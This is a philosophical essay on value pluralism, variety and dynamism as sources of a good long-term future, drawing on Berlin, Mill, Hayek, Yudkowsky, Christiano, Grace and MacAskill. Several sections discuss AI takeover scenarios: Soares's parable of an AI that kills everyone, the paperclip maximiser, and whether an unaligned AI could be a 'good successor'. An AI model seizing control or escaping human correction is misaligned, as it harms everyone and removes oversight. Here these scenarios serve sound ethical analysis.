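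The view's best-known defender is the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin, who summarised it in his lecture *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988). He opposed it to monism, the belief that every genuine question has one true answer, that there is a reliable way to find it, and that all the true answers fit together. Berlin thought that genuine goods often conflict even when everyone understands them correctly. In a short 1994 credo, quoted in Persuasion, he says that justice is not fully compatible with mercy, nor knowledge with happiness. For example, learning that she has an incurable disease does not make a person happier.

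Pluralism differs from relativism, which treats values like tastes. In *Isaiah Berlin on pluralism*, an extract from his last essay, Berlin (1998) denies that preferring kindness to concentration camps is like preferring coffee with milk. He believed that people can understand one another's values and reason about them. But he left some doubt about what makes values valid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Berlin, he called them human creations but also insisted that they are objective.

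Pluralism is also different from disagreement and from moral uncertainty. A judge can be torn between justice and mercy even when nobody disagrees with her and she is sure that both goods are real. Two monists can disagree with each other if one thinks that only pleasure counts and the other thinks that only satisfied desires do.

A pluralist's list of goods may also leave out variety, so getting from pluralism to a varied future takes an argument.

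### From many goods to many lives

The usual argument has four steps:

1. There are many basic goods.
2. No single life or society can realise all of them.
3. Realising more of them therefore takes different lives and different societies.
4. A future that realises more of them is better.

Berlin supports the second step by arguing that these goods conflict by their nature, so people could end the conflict only by giving some of them up. He called the idea of total human fulfilment a "chimera". The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), argues that different good lives call for different virtues, which one person cannot fully combine. For instance, a commander needs the habit of deciding quickly, and a scholar needs the habit of continuing to doubt. The political theorist Bhikhu Parekh makes a similar claim about societies. He holds that every culture neglects or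 suppresses some human values and capacities, as Heyd reports in *Cultural diversity and biodiversity* (2010).

Some of these conflicts arise only because time is short. A surgeon who lived for ten thousand years could also become a violinist, so very long lives would weaken the second step. Other conflicts would remain, because nobody can spend her whole life in one village and also be a lifelong wanderer, and no society can raise every child in a shared faith and also raise every child to choose among faiths.

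### One good mixture, repeated everywhere

Even if no single life can include every good, a pluralist might think that some mixture of goods is best and want everyone to have it. Suppose there are a hundred people and only two goods, friendship and discovery. A life devoted to friendship produces 10 units of friendship and no discovery, and a life devoted to discovery does the reverse. A mixed life produces 4 units of each, because each pursuit interrupts the other.

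| Way to score the world | All devoted to friendship | Half devoted to each | All living the mixed life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up both goods | 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Multiply the two goods within each life, then add up the lives | 0 | 0 | 1,600 |
| Add the square roots of the two totals | 31.6 | 44.7 | 40 |

If we simply add up the goods, we have no reason to prefer the varied world to the world of friends. Multiplying them suits someone who thinks a good life needs balance, and she should choose a hundred copies of the mixed life. The varied world comes out best only if we use square roots, which make each further unit of a good count for less.

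Even then, the result depends on how much is lost when one life combines the goods. If a mixed life produced 6 of each, the world of mixed lives would score higher on all three measures. The argument therefore also needs the premises that devoted lives produce more than mixed ones and that a good adds less to the world when there is already a lot of it. MacAskill makes an assumption similar to the second premise about types of experience.

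A pluralist might instead give special value to a good's being realised at all, so that the only musician in history would matter more than the millionth. But one musician is enough to secure that value, just as one friendship was enough when each attribute counted only once. Berlin also thought that the number of human values is finite, "let us say 74, or perhaps 122, or 26" (quoted in Shunya's *Berlin on Pluralism*, 2007). If there are 122 goods and each needs a life of its own, 122 kinds of life would realise them all, and the other lives in a civilisation of trillions could be copies.

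Many Lives has far more variety than that. To justify it, a pluralist has to say that different ways of realising the same good also add value, so that two friendships are worth more if they differ. This may be true, but it is a claim about the value of variety, and it doesn't follow from there being many goods.

### If mixtures cannot be compared

Berlin would have rejected the table because he denied that different goods share a common unit of measurement. If they don't, there may be no best mixture.

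Raz offers a test for this kind of incomparability. Suppose a career in music is neither better nor worse than a career in law. If the two were equal, a slightly better-paid legal career would be better than the musical one. Many people would say that the better-paid legal career still isn't better. If they are right, the two original careers are incomparable rather than equal.

If lives are incomparable in this way, nobody can defend a world of lawyers by saying that law is the best life. But this doesn't show that a world of lawyers and musicians would be better, so incomparability doesn't give us a reason to favor variety.

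Too much incomparability would undermine the case for variety. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes moderate pluralists, who think people can judge particular cases even though there is no formula for weighing goods, from radical pluralists, who think people cannot compare goods at all. With fixed resources, more of one good usually means less of another, so a radical pluralist could seldom rank Many Lives above Copies. A moderate pluralist could, but might also judge one mixture better than every alternative. Berlin seems closer to the moderate view in practice, since he thought anyone facing a conflict of values should first avoid extremes of suffering.

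### The human horizon

Berlin thought human nature limits what can be a value. In the 1988 lecture, quoted in Philocrites' *Relativism or pluralism?*, he said people can pursue many different ends and still be "fully rational, fully men", provided that they can understand one another. He described these ends as lying within a common human horizon, meaning that other people can imagine how someone could live for such an end, even if they would never do so themselves. Berlin gave no complete list of what human nature allows, but he thought people could recognise a human way of life without a formula, just as they can tell a human face from a non-human one.

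We can understand an end without approving of it. A historian may grasp why Roman crowds enjoyed watching gladiators and still find the fights horrible. Berlin based such condemnation on a core of values that he thought nearly all people share.

Nobody in Noise has any ends, so the horizon applies only to someone outside who wants such a world to exist. In his last essay, Berlin imagines people who worship trees only because they are made of wood, and not because they are sacred or symbolise fertility. He says he would not know what these people meant. Someone who wants a universe of unrepeated dust "because it is varied", and can say nothing more, is similarly hard to understand. She could add that the patterns are beautiful, but then she values beauty, and has to explain why it matters where nobody will see it. Her wish is perhaps less baffling than the worship of wood, since many readers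 of Baum and Owe will understand why they want three different objects in their capsule.

Strange Lives is harder to classify. People can understand a life without being able to share it, as someone with no ear for music can understand a musician's devotion. If patient study would reveal what the inhabitants live for, their ends are within the horizon. Yudkowsky, however, imagines life stories that he could never follow.

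Berlin counts only values that a person can pursue while remaining recognisably human. If this horizon is a limit on what is good, lives beyond it have no value. That seems arbitrary, since it would make an alien's joy worthless just because humans were too limited to understand it. If the horizon is instead a limit on what humans can recognise as good, Strange Lives might be excellent, but people would struggle to distinguish its flourishing from an elaborate form of misery.

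Soares can wish alien minds well without understanding what they enjoy. But someone choosing between Strange Lives and Many Lives would still need evidence that the aliens enjoyed anything. The horizon gives that person a reason to be cautious about Strange Lives, but not to rank it low.

### Variety as a result of freedom

Another argument for many ways of life starts from people's control over their own lives. In the 1790s, the Prussian scholar Wilhelm von Humboldt wrote that a person's true purpose is to develop all her powers into a harmonious whole. He thought this requires both freedom and a variety of situations, because even a free person develops less in monotonous surroundings.

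John Stuart Mill took the epigraph of *On Liberty* (1859) from Humboldt. He compared human nature to a tree that needs to grow on all sides, not a machine built to a model. He wanted people to be free to try different ways of life, which he called "experiments in living", as long as they do not harm others. He valued these experiments partly as a process of discovery and partly because they let people direct their own lives. Mill thought that a person's own way of arranging her life is best for her because it is her own, even if someone else could design one that is better in itself.

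Mill wanted better people and a society that kept developing, not people who were as different as possible. In a passage that Heyd quotes, he welcomes the mixing of nationalities because it softens their extreme forms and fills the gaps between them. In Stirling's terms, this could increase the number of kinds while reducing the disparity between them.

If freedom is what matters, variety is only a likely result, and free people may choose similar lives. Heyd gives the example of Yiddish newspapers in America, which served Jewish immigrants from eastern Europe. The immigrants' children grew up reading English and had no interest in them. Mill would ask whether social pressure had caused the change, since he feared that public opinion, mass education and commerce were making people alike. But if the children chose freely, someone who values only self-direction has nothing to regret. She would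 object to a government that assigned everyone a different life, even though the result might be as varied as Many Lives.

Robert Nozick describes a society built on free choice in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He lists people as different as the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, the actress Elizabeth Taylor and the baseball player Yogi Berra, and doubts that one kind of life or community would be best for all of them. He asks the reader to imagine designing a world where everyone may stay or leave for a world they design themselves, and the people in those worlds may do the same. A world is stable only if nobody in it would rather live in another world that they can imagine and that others would be willing to join.

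The nearest real equivalent is a framework in which people can form communities, join any that will accept them, and leave when they like. A community may be strict and uniform internally, but it may not force its way of life on outsiders. Nozick expected a great range of communities, so society as a whole could be varied even if many of its communities were not.

That expectation depends on people wanting different things. If everyone preferred the same sort of community, only that sort would be stable, and the framework would still work as he intended. Free choice lets people who differ form different communities, but it doesn't guarantee that people will differ. A civilisation that could design new minds could give them all the same tastes, and they would then freely choose the same sort of community. Real people also find it hard to leave their homes, and children don't choose where they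 grow up, so a community may last for reasons other than its members' preferences.

Raz connects freedom to variety more closely, because he thinks a person is autonomous only if she has an adequate range of options that differ in kind. He thinks evil options add nothing of value, which contradicts Carter's view that options have value whatever they are. Raz also argues that many options depend on shared practices. For example, nobody can be a surgeon in a society with no medicine, however free she is. If everyone chose the same life for long enough, the practices that supported other lives might disappear, and later generations would have less to choose from.

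Autonomy therefore gives a reason to keep some variety alive, but it is hard to say how much. Heyd objects that there is no objective standard for an adequate range of options, because what people count as a meaningful choice changes with their culture. He adds that a single culture can contain the options a person needs. According to Heyd, Raz does not value variety in itself and sees no reason to preserve fossilised cultures that no longer serve their members.

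### A culture that disappears by consent

Levy's assimilation machine removes most of these concerns, since the people it transforms are willing and may benefit. According to Baum and Owe, his examples are Inuit and Aboriginal Australians who become English-speaking Western liberals. Pluralism could explain why many people still feel a loss, but we would first have to rule out other explanations.

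The choice of examples matters because the majority has mistreated both peoples. Heyd thinks guilt about past injustice usually motivates policies that support threatened cultures, and he sees similar guilt in efforts to save eagles and buffalo. We can test for the influence of guilt by imagining a prosperous people whom nobody has ever mistreated and who all decide to join their neighbours.

The machine may also harm bystanders. Parekh argues that a neighbouring culture lets people see their own from outside and become less dogmatic, even if they would never join it. People lose this benefit when the neighbouring culture disappears, so the claim that "no one is worse off" has to account for them too. Good archives might make up for part of the loss, since people can learn from cultures that nobody lives in any more.

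If a sense of loss remains, it might come from the value of diversity in general. Heyd tests that idea by comparing cultures with species. People feel awe at species because evolution took so long to produce them without human help, but humans made their cultures and may let them die. People also respect a culture as the achievement of those who built it, while a species is not an achievement because evolution has no intentions. Concern for species is also selective. By one estimate, 99.9% of all species that ever existed are extinct, yet few people regret the loss of the dinosaurs or would feel shame at losing a kind of rat.

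Heyd concludes that the analogy between the two kinds of diversity is weak. He is inclined to think that diversity can be valued for its own sake, but only because people appreciate it. On this view, diversity would have no more value than the treasures of the Louvre in a world without humans. Baum and Owe could reply that people may have one reason to protect species, another to protect cultures, and a further reason to value diversity in both. Heyd's comparison makes that common reason less necessary but doesn't rule it out.

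A change to Levy's machine could help separate the explanations. Suppose it turns the minority into members of the majority, but also turns some willing members of the majority into a new people with an equally distinctive culture. The number of cultures, their sizes and how much they differ stay the same. Someone who cares only about diversity should no longer object, so anyone who still does may be mourning a good, or a combination of goods, that existed only in the old culture.

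Pluralists can explain this second reaction if they accept that realising a good somewhere has special value. This also explains why people would not miss everything about the old culture. The end of a cruel initiation rite would be no loss, and pluralists would have no reason to regret the old culture's disappearance if the majority already had everything good in it.

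## The fragility argument: whether variety survives without human values

In *Value is Fragile*, his 2009 essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values reliably and in detail. He denies that a varied future will come about on its own. Someone who prefers Many Lives to Copies may think it will, because perhaps any advanced mind would tire of repetition and look for something new.

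He says that a full defence would draw on about three quarters of the posts he had written for the blog Overcoming Bias, and he does not list his premises. The argument seems to be this:

1. A good future needs several features at once, including consciousness and variety. Some of them matter so much that losing just one removes nearly all the value.
2. The future will contain these features only if something with the power to shape it aims at them.
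3. Humans have these aims because of how they evolved. Intelligence alone does not produce them, and most possible sets of goals leave at least one out.
4. An agent that lacks one of these aims will not come to see the lack as a mistake, because it judges its choices by the goals it has.
5. A future shaped by goals that do not come from human values will therefore almost certainly lack something crucial, and will contain almost nothing of worth.

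The argument has two parts, and a person can accept either one and reject the other. The first is a claim about value, that variety is worth little without other features, such as consciousness. The second is a prediction that a future without human values would not even be varied.

Neither requires the future to look human. Yudkowsky starts with an imagined critic who calls him a bigot for wanting to bind the future to human prejudices. He answers that success would look like Strange Lives. He wants the future to inherit people's morals and their "metamorals", the standards by which they revise those morals, so their descendants could end up with very different customs and pleasures. Without that inheritance, he expects a future like one made by a paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

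### Three minds with one value missing

Yudkowsky illustrates the claim about value with three minds, each of which has nearly all human values but lacks one.

The mind without boredom replays a single excellent experience forever. This example will persuade people who already dislike repetition, but not those who think only the total amount of pleasure matters. One commenter on Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) saw no reason to avoid turning into pure pleasure once people had met their other obligations, such as preventing suffering elsewhere.

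Another mind wants the feelings that people enjoy but does not care whether they are about anything real. It feels that it has made a great discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, when it has done none of these things. Yudkowsky calls this future repetitive because the mind's sense of novelty is false, but the mind could have a different dream every night rather than being amazed by the same one. Those different dreams would contain a great variety of experience, and a hedonist would not object to them. They lack contact with reality, so the example has more to do with what welfare is than with variety.

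The mind that does not value experience makes real discoveries that nobody enjoys, as in Unfelt Invention. This illustrates well the claim that variety without consciousness is worth little, but it counts against the prediction that variety won't survive without human values, because here it does.

Soares goes further in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. In one of his parables, an AI engineer who values complexity is pleased to think that an AI's goals will be complex. The AI then kills everyone on Earth and on other inhabited worlds, and fills galaxies with roughly human-shaped puppets. No two of their utterances are alike, and many depend chaotically on the puppets' surroundings. Nobody is watching, because the AI never had feelings and has long since had itself taken apart. This universe has the complexity the engineer wanted, but Soares presents it as bleak. Someone who agrees with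 him can object to losing human values without predicting that variety would disappear.

All these examples remove a value completely, and Yudkowsky accepts that not every such loss would destroy the future's value. A future without humour would be worse, but few people would call it worthless. The argument gets weaker the more human values are like humour in this way.

### Why new colours do not relieve boredom

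Someone who played the same level of Super Mario Brothers forever, with slightly different pixel colours each time, would be bored even though the number of distinct images kept rising. Yudkowsky's explanation in *In Praise of Boredom* is that something is new, roughly, if it contains something to learn that earlier insights do not cover. A slightly darker shade of red teaches the player nothing about the game.

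This does not explain why people are right not to get bored with breathing, which teaches them nothing either. Yudkowsky suggests that some repetition is acceptable because, like cell division and the laws of physics, it happens at a very low level and supports everything else. Repetition is also acceptable at a very high level, where one activity leaves room for a huge number of different ones. A scientist who got bored with changing her beliefs in response to evidence, and instead believed whatever she read on an internet forum, would make no more discoveries. People should look for novelty between these levels.

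He illustrates the danger with a conscious chess program that is happy because every game is different. It then gains the ability to watch its own code and sees the same evaluation and sorting steps at every move. If the program let this repetition bore it, it would stop enjoying the games, even though they would be as varied as before.

Boredom therefore works like a set of weights on attributes. Shades of colour get almost no weight, new strategies get a lot, and the basic method of thinking gets none. Another species could weight them differently. Aliens satisfied by new shades would seem to humans to do the same thing endlessly. More easily bored aliens might look at one day of one human life and see no reason to look at another. Humans would find these aliens' civilisation chaotic, because nobody in it would play a game long enough to become good at it.

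The economist Robin Hanson, commenting on the essay, asked whether this was the human concept of boredom or only Yudkowsky's. He pointed out that many people are happy to keep winning in the same way for years, and may want a new car every year for its status, not for anything they learn from it. Yudkowsky replied that these lives look repetitive only from a distance, since the same people do not watch the same film every time they go to the cinema.

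The reply shows that people dislike very close repetition, but Hanson's examples still suggest that many want less novelty than Yudkowsky does. Another commenter contrasted people who enjoy thousands of rounds of Mario Kart with people who need each new Final Fantasy game, and asked how the two groups should share resources if the second group's fun takes far more energy.

Human boredom also has little bearing on Copies. Each life in Copies can be as varied as any human life, and nobody has to live it twice. A mind that inherited human boredom could therefore avoid repeating its own experiences and still fill the universe with copies of one interesting life. To object, it would also need to care about variety across lives, which is the further step MacAskill defends.

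### How much exploring is useful?

Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent agent need not share human boredom. An agent that never tries anything new may miss something better, but in his view an efficient agent needs far less exploration than a bored human would want.

Suppose an agent has two methods for making paperclips, one that works 50% of the time and one that works 60% of the time. It does not know which is which and learns about a method only by trying it. If it settles on the first method that seems to work, it might get stuck with the worse one, so it has to keep testing both.

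In 1985 the statisticians Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins worked out how little testing is enough. They considered learners that do well in the long run whatever the success rates turn out to be. Over a large number of tries n, such a learner must expect to use the worse method at least about ln(n)/d times, where

d = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.0204

Here d is the average evidence from one try of the worse method that its success rate is not 60%. The most efficient learners get close to this minimum in the long run.

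| Total tries | Tries of the worse method | Share of all tries |
|---|---|---|
| One million | About 680 | 0.07% |
| One billion | About 1,020 | 0.0001% |
| One trillion | About 1,350 | 0.0000001% |

The agent never quite stops exploring, but it spends almost all its time repeating the better method. Yudkowsky expects a paperclip maximiser to behave similarly. It would put a lot of resources into research at first, then less and less as the gains shrank. It could also do much of its exploring by calculation, without trying each method in the world.

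The example has only two methods and fixed success rates. If the rates changed after every million tries, and the agent knew when they had changed, it would need about 680 tries of the worse method in every million, or 680,000 in a billion instead of about 1,020. Rivals that kept inventing new strategies could have a similar effect. The number of methods matters even more. With a million inferior methods, an agent that had only a million tries could not test each of them twice, and would still be searching at the end. Some of Yudkowsky's critics add that learning to expand through a galaxy would require experiments so large that exploration could take a very long time.

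These replies weaken the prediction that a future without human values would be uniform. But an agent that explores only to make paperclips produces only variety that might help to make them. It has no reason to vary the paperclips themselves, or to let anyone enjoy the search. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who all play the best video game found so far while unconscious AIs look for a better one. That civilisation would combine a little of Unfelt Invention with a monoculture. An agent that wanted novelty for its own sake would explore more, but it might be satisfied with something as worthless as Yudkowsky's encryption device.

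### Good futures that nobody planned

Natural selection is an obvious problem for the premise that valuable things appear only when something aims at them, because it has no aims yet produced beings who enjoy discovery and friendship. Hanson, who had read the essays behind the argument and still rejected the conclusion, asked whether Yudkowsky thought the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values. Yudkowsky answered that evolution's path looks fortunate because humans judge it by the values it gave them.

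If evolution gave humans a desire for novelty, it might do something similar elsewhere. Yudkowsky rated the chance that an evolved alien species would share the human desire for a steady supply of novelty as "medium". He rated it as "low" for a paperclip maximiser that came from self-improving code or careless programming. These are guesses, but they suggest that a future without *human* values could still be good if the values that shaped it had evolved in a similar way.

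Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, takes this possibility seriously. He calls an AI aligned if it tries to do what the people it works for want, and he asks whether any unaligned AI would be a "good successor". By this he means an AI he would rather give control of the world than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and the future with an aligned AI is worth 100, a good successor's future must be worth more than 90.

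Christiano thinks people who welcome whatever an AI chooses to do are too quick to compare AIs to children. He thinks they could as easily compare AIs to corporations, and imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of some strange version of profit. He also distinguishes whether an AI deserves kindness from whether its goals are good. An AI might deserve decent treatment because it can suffer, and still want a terrible future.

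His best candidate for a good successor is a civilisation produced by rerunning evolution inside a computer, which would then be given control. He calls this strategy implausible, but he doubts that moral value depends on fine details of human history, such as the exact size of the planet. He guessed that the flourishing of unaligned AIs could recover about 25% of the value lost by failing to build an aligned one, though further thought might move this to 0% or above 90%. He would still much prefer an aligned AI, because it would let people keep thinking before they made an irreversible choice.

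Christiano does not expect much value to arise by accident. If people would not be happy for an AI to get what it wants, he thinks a chance overlap between its goals and theirs probably won't help, because nothing will be trying to create good experiences. This supports Yudkowsky's premise about aims, at least for powerful agents, which leave less to chance than natural selection does.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, which quotes Christiano, suggests that people often expect little of value from unaligned AIs because they picture a paperclip maximiser. Its evidence is a Twitter poll, which may show what people picture but cannot show what such AIs would want. The paperclip example does make it seem too easy to conclude that unaligned AIs would create little of value, since a critic could accept that a universe of paperclips is worthless and still expect real AIs to have more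 interesting goals.

Soares would also be delighted by AIs that cared about conscious beings everywhere, but he thinks people will get them only by working out how to build them. In his parable of the ant queen, humans assume that every conscious being will respect every other, and the queen's drones answer, "that's a you thing". The parable shows that a conscious, intelligent being could lack cosmopolitan values, but not how likely this is. Soares says he is stating his position without spending much time arguing for it.

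His claim that cosmopolitan values are themselves particular values is better supported. According to a comment on *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future*, someone who embraced every difference in values would seem to have no preferences at all. She could not prefer Strange Lives to a universe run by the ant queen.

### Is a close approximation enough?

Katja Grace, in *But exactly how complex and fragile* (2019), doubts that small errors would ruin everything. She notes that Yudkowsky's examples leave out whole values, which is like describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. A person writing rules for drawing faces might well make that mistake, but a machine-learning system trained on many pictures learns to produce faces that look right most of the time. Grace expects that a system trained on many examples of human flourishing would also come much closer to human values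 than a written list would. OMNI, which uses a language model to judge what people find interesting, is a modest example of this approach applied to boredom.

Whether a close approximation is safe to maximise depends on where its errors are. It is safe if the errors are small everywhere. Suppose a system scores futures from 0 to 100 and is never wrong by more than 5. It gives the best future, truly worth 100, a score of at least 95. The future it ranks highest must score at least as much, so that future is truly worth at least 90.

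A system that ignores repetition is not close in this sense. It might give a score of 100 to an endlessly repeated moment that is worth almost nothing, and a powerful agent would seek out that future. A learned system could judge ordinary lives accurately but make a similar error about futures unlike its training examples. A commenter on Grace's post makes this objection, and expects any maximiser to find and exploit such bugs in its model of human morality. An agent could also have an accurate model of what people value and not act on it, as a con artist may know what his victims want.

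Grace also argues that errors matter less if people can correct them. The illustrations assume that one AI takes over suddenly and keeps its values forever. If AI systems gain influence gradually, people can modify or replace them, much as laws and social pressure restrain corporations whose aims differ from the public's. She would compare how fast people correct AI systems with how fast those systems gain influence. She suggests that by the time the systems make most decisions, they may be good enough to produce a wonderful utopia, though not the best one imaginable. This is her quick judgement about an empirical question, and she says she has seen little analysis of it.

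### How narrow is the target?

A wonderful utopia might still have only a small fraction of the value that was possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and a "mostly-great" future as one worth at least half as much. They consider a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people who can choose from a diverse range of cultures, and conclude that it probably would not be mostly great.

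One of their models scores a future by multiplying several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, a future at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48, but the average future scores only about 0.03, and fewer than 2% of futures reach half of the 99.9th-percentile score. Suppose a future has 0.9 on four factors and 0.05 on diversity. Its factors average 0.73, but their product is only 0.033, because the low value for diversity removes most of the future's value. The model makes Yudkowsky's first premise precise but doesn't independently support it, because multiplying the factors assumes that one failure can ruin the whole.

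Moorhouse and MacAskill's broader argument compares views about how value grows with resources. If value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, a near-best future has to use almost all the reachable galaxies for whatever produces the most value per unit of resources. A civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value. They find that most views that set a limit on value also set demanding conditions for a near-best future. A view can avoid this if it limits only the value of the difference humanity makes, and subtracts bad things from good ones before applying the limit, but they think such views have serious problems.

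A narrow target can be uniform. When value is proportional to resources, the reasoning behind tiling applies, and the best future repeats the most efficient arrangement of matter. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that this arrangement might be a whole planet with a long history or a brief experience of bliss in a computer the size of a sugar cube. On such a view the target is some kind of monoculture, so an agent that never got bored would have an advantage in reaching it.

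A future can also miss the target without producing "almost nothing of worth". Moorhouse and MacAskill count one future as more than twice as good as another if a 50% chance of the first and a 50% chance of extinction is better than the second for certain. Many people would refuse to risk extinction for a chance of improving on common-sense utopia, and Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion is not intuitively obvious. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against assuming that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one must be barren or hollow. Even without its harm and pain, the present world might achieve only a tiny fraction of the value that is possible.

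In his 2026 reply to comments on the Forethought draft, MacAskill quotes Yudkowsky's passage on boredom, mentions Grace's doubts, and argues that the target is very narrow if the Saturation View is right. Yudkowsky worries that the future will lose human values. In MacAskill's example of a future with only human-inspired lives, people could keep those values and still fall far short.

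## Dynamism: whether continual change gives a future its worth

Yudkowsky and MacAskill both judge a future by what it contains. Other people care more about whether it keeps changing, and they would be disappointed by a civilisation that had stopped trying new things, even if it were rich and varied.

Dynamism is continual, open-ended change through experiment, competition and selection. It differs from variety, since a museum can be extremely varied and never change. Hemlines that rise and fall every few years change constantly but soon stop adding new kinds of dress. Noise may also change all the time, but it has no dynamism because it involves no experiment and no pattern lasts by working better than another. Unfelt Invention has a great deal of dynamism. Many Lives might have none, if its people live in ways their ancestors settled on long ago.

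In *The Future & Its Enemies*, the journalist Virginia Postrel (1998) contrasts dynamism with "stasis", a controlled society that changes only when a central authority permits it. She writes that reactionaries want stasis because they value stability, and technocrats because they value control. Dynamists need not agree on what the future should look like, because support for "an open-ended process" unites them.

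People who praise that process may be making any of these claims:

- Dynamism is useful, because trial and error finds what people value.
- Striving and growth are part of a good life.
- Dynamism is itself what makes a future good.

### Finding out what nobody knows

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), a translation of a 1968 lecture, that market competition is worth having because nobody knows in advance what people want or who can make it most cheaply. If someone did, competition would be a wasteful way to act on that knowledge, just as it would be absurd to hold a race if everyone knew who would win. Much of the relevant knowledge is a person's ability to spot an opportunity in her own line of work, which she could not write down for a planner.

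*Progress and Its Enemies*, from the American think tank AEI, notes that Postrel builds on this idea. One of her examples is Disneyland's Autopia ride, which Walt Disney expected to teach children the rules of the road. The children smashed all but six of the original thirty-six cars, and the park rebuilt the ride to keep the cars in their lanes.

This argument makes dynamism instrumentally valuable, so its strength depends on how much is left to discover. Suppose a civilisation tries out ways of life one at a time. Each is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100, and everyone can later adopt the best one found. After n trials, the best has an expected value of 100 × n/(n + 1), which is 50 after one trial, 80 after four and 90 after nine. The tenth trial adds only about 0.9. If each trial reduces total value by 1, the civilisation should stop after nine and adopt the best way of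 life everywhere, so trial and error leads to a monoculture in this case.

Hayek would deny that the options and the scores stay fixed. In his 1960 chapter *The Common Sense of Progress*, he describes progress as a process in which people's values and desires keep changing, and says people can see the next range of possibilities only once they have advanced far enough. For example, nobody could have wanted to direct films before films existed. If each discovery reveals further options, the search may never end, though nobody knows whether it could continue for billions of years.

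It is also hard to tell how well the search works. Hayek admits that nobody can check whether competition has found everything worth finding, because that would require knowing the answer already. People can only compare societies that rely on competition with those that do not, and he thinks the competitive ones have clearly done better. But a market that is good at finding what buyers will pay for may be worse at finding what makes their lives go well. *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013) uses Hayek's own premise against him, arguing that because innovation has unpredictable consequences, its benefit to the common good is ambiguous.

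Hayek concedes that progress forces many unwanted changes on people. His example is the peasants of Europe's remote mountain valleys, whose settled way of life may suddenly be threatened by developments they had no part in. He suspects that a majority, if asked about every change, would reject so many that progress would stop. This is awkward for the idea that progress finds what people value. He answers that the same people also want better health and education, which they can get only if progress continues.

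### Can anyone rank futures in advance?

The Cosmos Institute criticizes the Saturation View using Hayek's argument that knowledge of what is worth wanting is scattered among artisans, traders, communities and families, and that some of it exists only in practice. People add to this knowledge through what Mill called experiments in living, and by arguing about the results. The Institute thinks MacAskill's map of experiences replaces all this with the settled intuitions of one philosopher and his collaborators.

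The Institute also cites the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that if human knowledge grows, people cannot anticipate today what they will know only tomorrow. Popper was attacking writers who claimed to foresee the course of history, whereas MacAskill compares possible histories without predicting which will happen. But later knowledge could still overturn his comparisons, just as it might have overturned those of a medieval monk who ranked future societies by how many of their members prayed.

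The Institute's essay supports reading this criticism either as a defence of open processes or as a denial that anyone can rank outcomes. On the more modest reading, some futures are better than others, but nobody can yet calculate which. The Saturation View could withstand that objection, because MacAskill could treat his map as a draft for people to correct as they learn.

On the bolder reading, value does not exist until people work it out by living. The Institute calls variety "the condition under which value itself comes into being". If so, today's ranking of futures can be neither right nor wrong. But the essay also grants that some futures are "(much) better than others", which is hard to reconcile with this reading.

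The Institute could instead rank processes, as Hayek does. He thinks judging a market's results on one scale is misleading, because the people in it have different aims. But he thinks one can ask whether a set of rules improves the prospects of a person picked at random. This position is coherent, but it still involves some judgment of outcomes. Suppose two sets of rules allow equal freedom to experiment, but under one a tenth of the population ends up in agony. Anyone who prefers the other set for that reason is judging outcomes. Ranking Noise below Many Lives also requires no more experiments, since nobody in Noise could ever discover that it was good.

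### Striving within a life

Hayek writes that "progress is movement for movement's sake", but he values the movement because people enjoy their intelligence by learning new things, not because change is good wherever it leads. He thinks it is probably impossible to say whether people are happier than they would have been if progress had stopped a thousand years ago, but that this does not matter because what counts is the successful striving. He quotes Adam Smith, who called the stationary state of society dull and the declining state melancholy.

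On this view, striving is part of welfare. An objective list theory can include it directly, while a hedonist would count it only if people enjoyed it. In *High Challenge*, Yudkowsky points out that some goals are worth reaching even though the work of reaching them isn't worth doing for its own sake. People who want to cure cancer want a world without cancer, and would happily skip the work. Curing it is an excellent project now, but it could not occupy a galactic civilisation forever. For the long run, he wants activities worth doing for their own sake.

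A good life may need striving without needing a changing society. Hayek argues that in a stationary society about as many people fall as rise, so most people can enjoy success only if society advances fairly fast. His argument holds for rank, or for shares of a fixed income, but not for skill, because one child can learn the violin without making another child worse at it. Each generation could master the same crafts as the last, and everyone in Copies could struggle through the same difficult and rewarding career.

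Rapid change can also make striving more painful. Hayek admits that people in a progressive society keep seeing things that only a few can have yet, and that such a society disregards the pain of wanting them. A desire theorist has to count those unmet desires against progress.

### A happy world with nothing left to discover

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what would be left for people to do if AI went extraordinarily well. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* describes two of the book's scenarios. In one, technology does all economically valuable work at almost no cost. In the other, which is more radical, AI is better than people even at parenting.

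We can add that the machines have made every important discovery and that everyone is happy. One worry is that such a world would not be interesting to look at, which Bostrom distinguishes from being good to live in. An observer who had followed its history up to the last discovery would learn little from the rest, though its inhabitants could still learn a great deal.

Suppose the archives hold ten million theorems, stories and pieces of music, each worth a week's attention. Taking up a new one every week would require about 190,000 years, so a person who lived for a century would never come close to finishing. Someone who lived forever would eventually run out, unless she forgot some of them or became able to enjoy new things.

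The inhabitants of the finished world could not be the first to discover anything, and MacAskill's example of the South Pole suggests that being first has special value. But few people have that chance even in a dynamic civilisation. If a trillion people live for a century each and together make a million discoveries a year, at most about one person in ten thousand will be the first to discover something, even if nobody makes more than one discovery. For nearly everyone, life in the finished world could be just as full of things to learn. Someone who prefers a world with open questions, even if everyone's life goes equally well in both, values discovery apart from what it does for people.

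### Rising diversity since the first stars

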